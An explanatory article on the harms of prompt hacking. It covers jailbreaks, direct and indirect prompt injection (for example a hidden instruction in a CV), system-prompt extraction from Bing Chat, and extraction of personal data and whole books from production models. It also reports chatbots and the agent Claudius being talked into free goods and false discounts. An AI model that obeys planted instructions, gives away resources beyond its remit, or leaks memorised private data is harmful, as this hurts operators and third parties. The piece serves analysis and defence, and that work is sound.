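# Prompt hacking harms: private data, content filters and misinformation

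## What prompt hacking is and how its harm can be judged

Prompt hacking is the practice of using text to make a language model act against the intentions of its makers, operators or users. A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of writing, continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as assistants that search mail, summarise documents and operate other software. A prompt is any text the model receives as input. People can instruct a model in ordinary language, so they can also misdirect it that way, and many prompt hackers cannot program.

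According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. In September the data scientist Riley Goodside showed it in public with a simple translation app, and a day later the programmer Simon Willison defined it under the name "prompt injection". The effects IBM lists range from a chatbot saying something silly to stolen account details and an email worm that researchers built as a demonstration. The harm is hard to judge because the same technique can be used for a joke or for theft.

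### What a model receives

A user's message to a chatbot is only part of what the model reads. The operator (the company that runs the product) has usually written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that come before the conversation and define what the product is for and what it must refuse. Software combines these instructions with the user's message and any text the product fetches from the web or from files.

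The model receives all of this as one continuous stream, with labels marking each stretch as system prompt, user message, fetched material and so on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels are meant to show which parts have more authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use information from a fetched web page but should not follow instructions in it.

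Older software enforces that kind of rule mechanically. A well-built database query keeps the command separate from the name a customer types in, so the database can never run the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and training has to teach it to tell instructions from material to be processed, which it learns imperfectly. Ye and colleagues measured the internal activity of several models and found that how a passage sounds affects the model's representation of who is speaking more than the passage's label does.

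The confusion also occurs when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing jobs in which the user pastes a text and then, on the line below, types a casual remark that asks for nothing. Each model worked the remark into the edited text in between 7.7 and 66.7 percent of cases. Among the three frontier models, the rates were 19 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. One model, asked to tidy a technical question, added the user's remark about barely sleeping to the question.

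Markers around the pasted text cut those three rates to 2, 3 and 12 percent, and an added instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers brought all three to zero. This more or less solves the problem for editing, but it shows much less about security, because the remarks were harmless and nobody had written them to get past the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers and labels useful practice but not "a hard security boundary". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and adds that even a solution would leave a gap, because a model that obeys no foreign instruction can still act on a false fact that someone planted.

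### Three kinds, and a dispute about the borders

Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, divide prompt hacking into jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking.

Jailbreaking bypasses a model's safeguards so that it produces what it would otherwise refuse. These safeguards, or content filters, include refusals learned in training and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block the ones they rate as dangerous. Most jailbreaks work for only a narrow range of requests, but a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

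Prompt injection overrides the operator's instructions with text from someone the operator had no reason to trust. In the direct form, the attacker types that text into the product. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in a page, email or document that the model later reads while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who adds a line to a CV, hidden from the recruiter, that instructs the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. The applicant never uses the software directly.

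Prompt leaking draws out the system prompt itself, which the operator may regard as a trade secret.

Other writers classify these attacks differently. Schneier (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, reproduces the abstract of the paper on HackAPrompt, a global prompt hacking competition, and that abstract names only injection and jailbreaking. IBM treats a leaked prompt as one possible effect of injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, from the software security body OWASP and from MITRE ATLAS, list jailbreaking under injection. Schulhoff (2024) once held the same view, but reports in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* changing position after an argument on X.

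Willison (2024), quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguishes prompt injection, which requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, from jailbreaking, which attacks the safety filters built into the model. By these definitions, the CV trick is an injection but not a jailbreak, because a safety filter would not block the approval of a candidate. The distinction matters to anyone buying a defence, because a product that stops one may not stop the other. It is little help in judging harm, since neither term describes an attack's consequences.

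### Why a count of successes does not measure harm

Rababah and colleagues rate the risk of jailbreaking as "very high", leaking as "high" and injection as "moderate to high". Such a ranking seems hard to defend, because the harm from one type of attack depends on what the model can access. Goodside's injection made a translation app print a taunt instead of a French translation. An injection of the same type, aimed at an assistant with access to files and email, could make it forward private documents to someone with no right to them, which security people call exfiltration. David C limits the possible damage to whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can use.

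Researchers mostly count successful attacks instead of judging their harm. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of forbidden requests on a list for which an attack obtained an answer that a judge counted as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate can be a very poor measure of safety.

Attack success rates can misstate harm partly because of the requests chosen for testing. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Models given the set without any attack still produced "success" rates of 31 to 52 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the set's ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy, two clearly did not, and seven were borderline.

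An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which a 1 percent chance rises to about 60 percent after 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack. The 60 percent figure is correct for an attacker who keeps trying, but it can't be compared with another study's single-attempt figure.

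The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is nearly always another program, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight types of attack on three open models and scored the results in three ways. The type that relies on translation succeeded 96 percent of the time according to a judge that checks only for the wording of a refusal, but 2.7 percent of the time according to one that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. When they read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

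Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic behind such gaps. Let α be the true success rate. The measured rate is then, on average,

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

When real successes are rare, α is small and the second term can swamp the first.

Biroli's human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows this happening. The audit drew on a pool of four million answers that one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave to 400 harmful requests while under attack. Two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, had already scored the pool. Biroli took 500 answers from five groups, labelled them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted an answer as harmful if it supplied any of the requested harmful content, even in degraded form. The results leave out 37 answers marked as unsure.

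| Verdict of the judges | Answers in the pool | Harmful, of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench flagged | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting by group size, only 14 percent of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged as jailbreaks were harmful (95 percent interval: 9 to 23). The share was 79 percent for HarmBench and 88 percent for answers that both judges flagged. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, HarmBench caught only 30 percent, while Granite Guardian caught 85 percent.

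In the last row of the table, three of 96 answers were harmful ones that the judges had missed. The same share of 3.8 million answers is more than 100,000, several times the number of harmful answers the two judges found between them. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three cases, but even at the low end of its interval, about 1 percent, the judges missed more harmful answers than they found. The count therefore left out harmful answers as well as including harmless ones.

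The 14 percent comes from one judge, one weak model and answers cut off after 96 tokens, or about seventy words, so it should not be read as the error rate of jailbreak research. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the failed attacks in one dataset and 3.9 percent in the other. These rates are not comparable with the 14 percent, which measures something different. Biroli's table implies that Granite Guardian also wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the harmless answers. In the dataset where JADES scored 3.9 percent, 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so roughly 87 percent of its flags were right. In Biroli's pool, harmful answers were scarce and Granite Guardian missed most of them, so a similar rate of false alarms meant that nearly all its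 flags were wrong.

Judges can also err mainly by being too lenient. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three automated judges against 600 human-labelled answers. The panel wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology.

Even a flawless judge could establish only that a forbidden text exists, not whether it was already in a library, whether anyone used it, or who was harmed.

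### Five questions about severity

Those facts lie outside the transcript, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. Whom does the hack harm? It may be the user, the operator, or a third party who never went near the system and had no chance to refuse the risk.
2. What did it yield beyond other available means? This is the capability gain: what the hacker can now do that a search engine, a textbook or an unguarded model would not already have allowed.
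3. How many people does it reach?
4. How easily can someone repeat it? A trick that works once, after days of effort, differs from a paragraph that anyone can copy.
5. Can anyone undo it? An operator can correct a wrong answer or close a flaw. Nobody can recall a private letter that a stranger has read.

Existing scales weigh some of these and neglect others. These scales include the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws, the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and the reward schedules companies use to pay outsiders who report problems.

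The doctored CV shows that some answers can point to minor harm and others to serious harm. The recruiter loses time, and an honest applicant loses a place. The gain over older methods is slight, since people have always lied on CVs. One document reaches one employer, but the hidden line is easy to copy and could work on many firms if they screen with similar software. An interview is easy to cancel, but the applicant whom the software passed over will probably never find out. If the same line were in an email to an assistant that can forward a mailbox, it would harm everyone who had ever written to that address, and fixing the software later would not make their messages private again.

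## Chatbot pranks and revealed instructions

Pranks on company chatbots are a mild form of prompt hacking. An early target, in September 2022, was a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to answer tweets about remote work with cheerful generalities. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), a few users found that they could override the bot's instructions with a tweet, and hundreds more joined in before the bot shut down.

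Much of what users got the bot to post was nonsense. In one exchange that Willison picked out, the bot posted a string of random letters and then, when a user asked for a threat, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The Decoder reported that some posts spread fake news or broke Twitter's rules. One user got the bot to post its instructions, which were to respond to tweets with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we".

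Willison told Ars Technica that such a hack "likely doesn't matter" if the only person who sees a tool's output is its user, who can at worst embarrass the company with a screenshot. The Remoteli.io bot did post publicly under the company's name, but readers could also see the tweets it was answering, so probably few of them took the threat seriously.

Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot. In December 2023, an X user named Chris Bakke tricked it into "agreeing" to sell a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for a dollar, according to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023). The Decoder describes how Colin Fraser posed as a manager and got the chatbot to cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add a weekend at a luxury resort. This less famous exchange is more awkward for the dealer,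 because 7 percent off looks like an ordinary deal, whereas nobody would believe that a dealer meant to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

The evidence for both bargains is screenshots. When The Autopian tried the chatbot about a day after the reports, the chatbot was already refusing questions unrelated to cars. Gizmodo reported that the head of Fullpath, which supplied the software, said that the logs showed users "were at it for hours", that the chatbot had resisted many attempts, and that it had never disclosed confidential dealership data. Fullpath had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account partly supports the screenshots, since people were clearly trying to trick the chatbot.

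The third well-known case involved almost no trickery. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot of the parcel company DPD to connect him with a human, so he asked it for a joke. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot then wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was and called the company "the worst delivery firm in the world". It also swore. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the service, according to Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear*. Beauchamp's post had more than 25,000 likes when TechInformed covered it, and his parcel was still missing. That was the only harm to a customer in any of the three cases, and it happened before the prank.

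### What a prank costs

The operator bears nearly all of the harm in these cases, and users gain no new capability, since anyone can write a rude poem about DPD without help. The tricks were easy to repeat, and hundreds of people repeated them on Twitter, which increased the embarrassment but did not change the kind of harm. DPD and Remoteli.io each lost a service for a time.

A prank can also embarrass the company that supplied the chatbot. The Information reported that Sierra, a startup that sells chatbot software, apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

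Off-topic answers also use computing time, which costs money. In March 2026 people noticed that the customer service chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, would answer programming questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that two developers connected it to coding software so that others could use it as a coding assistant at Chipotle's expense. Chipotle soon fixed the problem. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, compared this use of the chatbot to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket, and the legal scholar Yafit Lev-Aritz thought it made no meaningful difference to Chipotle's costs. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) was more concerned, saying the company had risked spending significant sums on answering such questions. Both views can be right, since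 a few off-topic questions cost very little but a permanent free connection open to anyone might have become expensive.

The harm from a prank is easier to measure when the chatbot can spend money. In November 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a vending machine business that Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had set up to be run by Claudius, an AI agent that was a version of Claude. Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Nearly 70 journalists had access. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to hold a free-for-all, and another got every price cut to zero by citing a nonexistent company rule. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which it gave away, and by then it had lost more than $1,000.

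Anthropic replaced it with a newer model and added a second AI agent as its boss. This worked until one of the journalists produced forged minutes of a board meeting, after which everything was free again. Anthropic had invited the newspaper to find such failures and said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, so the loss is weak evidence about the average shop. It does support David C's rule that the possible damage depends on the tools a model can use, since Claudius could give away the stock, while the dealership's chatbot could only write that it was selling a car.

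Bargaining software can resist such manipulation. Fortune (2024) described how George McGowan, a software engineer, tried to trick a negotiating chatbot called Nibble into selling him a £940 mattress for £500. The chatbot refused, and he paid £870.

### Promises that customers believe

A chatbot's promise can lead to a legal dispute. The Chevrolet dealer did not honour the one-dollar sale, CX Foundation reports, and a small British business did not honour its chatbot's offer in a similar dispute in 2026. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts that a customer spent an hour talking the British chatbot into larger and larger discounts, until it offered 80 percent off and made up a coupon code. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit, which the owner returned after cancelling the order. The British story comes entirely from an anonymous Reddit post,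 so the details may be wrong.

Hinojosa argues that the doctrine of apparent authority should bind businesses to what their chatbots promise. Apparent authority depends on what a business led its customers to believe its agent could do, whatever the agent's real instructions were. The main precedent Hinojosa discusses is a Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this outright (University of Sydney, 2026). Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*.

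But Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and had no reason to doubt the answer. Someone who has spent an hour pushing a chatbot towards an 80 percent discount can hardly say the same, and neither can Bakke. Hinojosa's argument is persuasive for customers like Moffatt but much weaker for the bargain hunter it begins with.

A more recent case also involved no trick or hacking. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records that a dealership's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car for an inflated price that matched the balance of his loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after press attention. Like Air Canada, BMW Toronto had to keep to what its chatbot had told a customer.

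### Prompt hacking as a competition

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt hacking contest that researchers organised in 2023, with OpenAI among the sponsors. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts, competing for prizes worth $37,500. Earlier studies had been small (one used 78 jailbreak prompts), and the organisers wanted a large public collection that others could use to study attacks and build defences.

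Contestants faced ten challenges. In each, a system prompt gave the model a job, such as translating a sentence or writing a story, and the contestant had to make it print "I have been PWNED" (gamers' slang for having lost badly) or a key hidden in the prompt. They could choose between GPT-3, ChatGPT and Flan-T5-XXL, an open model. The organisers picked a fixed phrase because a program could check for it and it was harmless.

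Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7 percent worked, compared with 83.2 percent of the 41,596 submitted for scoring. The challenges were the same, so the gap is mostly due to people submitting prompts they had already seen work. The organisers concluded that defences written into a prompt "do not work".

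It is less clear how much getting a model to print a silly phrase shows about real harm. Schulhoff and colleagues reason that someone who can make a model print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it print abuse, or the exact command that triggers an action in connected software. The inference about commands seems stronger than the one about abuse. Models are not safety-trained to refuse to print "I have been PWNED", so the contest measured whether people could override an operator's instructions, not whether they could get past a refusal. The organisers grant that printing a set phrase differs from extracting specific information. The models tested are also now several generations old.

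### Bing Chat's instructions

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to print its system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), the prompt included the code name Sydney for the chatbot, an instruction not to disclose that name, and rules about style, copyright and hurtful jokes. Willison (2023) quotes another instruction, which was to withhold the rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

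Language models can invent convincing text, so Liu's printout alone was weak evidence that the list was genuine. A day later another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, and on 14 February Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine. Its spokesperson called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls". Liu's original prompt had stopped working by Friday of the launch week, but he soon found another way to get the instructions.

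The revealed rules contained no passwords or user data, so it is hard to identify a victim. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot became public, and the company had an embarrassing first week.

### Whether a system prompt is a secret

Anthropic does not regard revealing a system prompt as a security problem. In a post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its jailbreak rules do not cover techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt. It adds that it does not intend to prevent these techniques and that it publishes the prompts itself. In its 2023 criteria for reporting flaws, Google counted prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information.

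OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the reasoning behind this position. OWASP advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. If a prompt contains a password, the mistake was putting it there. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the limit can exploit that knowledge only if the chatbot, rather than the bank's own software, enforces it. An operator may still want to keep a carefully written prompt from competitors, but a leak would then be a commercial loss for the operator alone.

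The opposing view is that a revealed prompt helps later attackers. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that attackers often begin by finding out which tools an assistant has, what permissions exist and what it will refuse. Each answer looks harmless, but together they let an attacker tailor an attack to the target. Researchers at Akamai, the security company where Meiri works, studied more than 170 assistants and found that one that resists a direct request for sensitive information may still reveal such details. OWASP's 2026 list has moved in this direction by widening "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure", which also covers things like tool descriptions and permissions. Meiri writes that the topic has gained prominence, although it ranked seventh on the 2025 list and, according to SC Media, ranks eighth on the 2026 list.

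If Meiri is right, attackers who have read a prompt should do better than attackers who have not, but there is little evidence that they do. Liu had no copy of Bing Chat's rules when he first extracted them, and the pranksters on Twitter did not need to see Remoteli.io's. HackAPrompt's contestants could see the prompt templates and still failed in more than nine out of ten practice attempts, but nobody competed without seeing them, so the contest cannot show how much it helped. Akamai's research shows that assistants disclose a lot, but not that later attacks succeed more often as a result. Akamai is also about to offer its customers a detector for this kind of probing. OWASP pointed out in 2025 that an attacker can work out many of the rules just by using the product, so knowing the exact wording helps less than it might seem.

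The argument is more plausible for assistants that can take actions. A list of an assistant's tools and who may use them would save an attacker much guessing, whereas Bing Chat's rules about jokes would not. SecureFlag, which trains programmers in security, explains the 2026 category similarly, saying that exposure matters when the hidden text holds secrets or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. This is close to Google's 2023 test but counts more kinds of text as sensitive. SecureFlag also advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover all of the hidden text.

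## Personal data and books drawn out of training data

The rules that two students got out of Bing Chat were text that Microsoft had put in the model's prompt. Prompt hackers can also extract text from a model's training data, including strangers' contact details and long passages from novels. This is possible because of memorization, in which a model retains passages from its training data closely enough to reproduce them. The extracted text comes from the model itself, not from a user's mailbox or other live accounts.

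### How researchers measure memorization

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish extractable from discoverable memorization. A passage is extractably memorized if an attacker with no access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. It is discoverably memorized if the model produces it when given the text just before it in the training data. Testers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it continues with the other 50. Earlier studies found that many models could complete roughly 1 percent of their training data this way.

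Only someone who already has the training text can run that test, so it is more useful to auditors than to attackers. To check how well it predicts what a real attack can recover, Nasr and colleagues ran it on 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-J, an open model. The test identified 5,010 of them as memorized. An attack carried out without any knowledge of the training data recovered 1,799 of those, a little over a third, along with 618 that the test had missed.

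The test misses passages partly because it makes a single attempt, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that followed its training text for 36 tokens and then diverged, because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Commercial chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness. With that kind of sampling, the same model reproduced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

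Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability instead of recording a yes or a no. If p is the chance that one attempt reproduces a passage, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts follows the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this comes to about 63 percent. Solving for n shows that an attacker needs n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts to reach a chosen probability q. For this passage, a 95 percent chance requires 299 attempts.

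Failed attempts matter little to an attacker who can recognise a successful one. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone trying to extract phone or credit card numbers can often check them by other means. They set no universal limit on the chance of extraction, but suggest that a company might accept a high chance for stock phrases and not for personal details. The company could also cap requests below the number an attacker would need.

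The formula applies to a single passage and misleads if p is an average over many. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of an open model called Comma on 1,000 passages from its training data, with ten attempts at nearly all of them. Single attempts succeeded 2.15 percent of the time. If every passage had that chance, ten attempts would recover about 20 percent of the passages. They recovered 3.1 percent, because most passages never came out, while those that did came out in about seven attempts out of ten. Repetition in the training data explains much of the difference between passages. Attempts succeeded 0.9 percent of the time on passages that occurred once in the data and 48.5 percent of the time on those that occurred at least ten times, although only 26 passages were in the second group. A much-copied novel is therefore probably at greater risk of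 extraction than a phone number from a single web page.

A match between a model's output and its training data does not always prove memorization, because a model can produce predictable text without having been trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes comparing each suspected passage with similar text from outside the training data. A failed attempt to extract a passage proves even less, because the passage can still be in the model, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes.

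### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first looked safer than other models. When Nasr and colleagues tried existing extraction methods on its gpt-3.5-turbo version, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more. They then found a prompt that made the model stop replying conversationally and output training text. They spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, program code, a bitcoin address and a real person's email signature with contact details.

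OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers could not check outputs against it directly. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens appeared there word for word. This method undercounts memorized text. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection.

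The researchers labelled 15,000 outputs for anything resembling personal data, such as a name with a birthday, a phone or fax number, an address or a social media handle. They report that 16.9 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal information. If that is a share of all 15,000, it comes to about 2,500 outputs, which seems high given the paper's statement elsewhere that they recovered the details of "dozens of individuals". Many of the details may have belonged to businesses, since the category included web addresses. The 16.9 percent figure applies to outputs produced under attack, not to ordinary ChatGPT answers.

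Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tested. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a copyright case, states that the company does not design its models to regurgitate training data and has built safeguards against it.

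The more lasting result is that such safeguards may reveal little about what a model has retained. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT, gave it the beginning of each one and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of them, while a sister model with less chat training completed 75 percent. Training ChatGPT to converse had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it, so an ordinary test would have made the model look fairly private.

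### Newer measurements of personal data

Leaks of personal details are hard to measure because the details are short. A 50-token match with the training data is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but a phone number is only a few tokens long, and any model can invent an email address that looks genuine. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only details that also appear in the training data. In its test, GPT-J responded to 5,000 requests containing no personal information with an average of 374 different email addresses from the correspondence of the energy company Enron.

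In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) selected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from training data and gave language models the text that preceded each one. Pythia-6.9b, another open model, reproduced 13.6 percent exactly. The smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7 percent, and the rate also rose with the amount of training. Some of the matches may be good guesses, since an email address that follows its owner's name is partly predictable.

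Both models are several years old, and researchers can study them closely because their training data is public. The results show that models can retain a detail as short as a phone number, but they are weak evidence of how often the leading assistants of 2026 would reveal one. Those assistants are much larger, which should increase memorization according to Subramani and colleagues' results, but they also have refusals and filters that Pythia lacks.

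### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They supplied the opening of each book, had the model continue, and measured the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

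| Model | Jailbreak needed to begin | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States, and of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain there. GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words of the Harry Potter book before refusing to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text from it when they started again at each chapter.

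Gemini is marked "No" because it complied with the first request without a jailbreak. In early trials, however, a filter against reciting copyrighted text activated, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings to avoid it. Grok 3 showed almost no resistance at either stage.

These results are close to worst cases, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that an open model had already memorized heavily, tuned the settings separately for each model and reported the run that recovered the most text. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and with one romance novel they failed at the first step on all four models. They warn against using the figures to rank the models. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and recovered nothing. That makes it very hard to explain the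 other results as lucky guesses.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, although Anthropic had by then removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. All four models now have successors, so the percentages, like the ChatGPT attack, are out of date, though they are more recent.

### Whether The New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT

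The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. An exhibit to its complaint showed ChatGPT producing near copies of many articles. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI also said that producing the copies took tens of thousands of attempts and involved exploiting a bug, according to the motion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

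The newspaper's side answered that the supposed hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products". In a court filing the next month, the newspaper argued that entering the opening words or sentences of an article was enough to get the rest, and that OpenAI was treating detecting a theft as the wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

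If OpenAI's account is right, prompt hacking produced the exhibit. But a prompt can extract a long article only if the model has memorized it or the prompt supplies the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers also recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT by giving it further training that weakened its safeguards. The hacking allegation is therefore a weak answer to the charge that the model contains the articles, but a better answer to the charge that ChatGPT competes with the newspaper by giving out its articles, since that depends on what ordinary users see.

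OpenAI has strong figures on ordinary use, though they come from its own legal brief. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles from the Times and the other news publishers in the case and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and that the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words. In a separate test, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 outputs, none of which contained verbatim copying.

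That last result is less impressive because, in the 2023 study, ChatGPT failed to complete over 90 percent of the passages it was known to have memorized. When OpenAI's expert tried to force copying, the outputs contained an average of 2.3 percent of the text of 19 articles. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models closed to the public, and by OpenAI's count obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles they tried to extract.

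Twenty-four in 20 million is about one in 830,000 conversations, but even that low rate would produce 1,200 instances in a billion conversations. The rate may also have changed over time. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over 88 million outputs from before it installed a filter against regurgitating books and articles.

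The search for evidence has also compromised the privacy of users who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* recounts that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion private conversations, and that the court eventually made OpenAI provide 20 million, after steps to remove or mask personal details.

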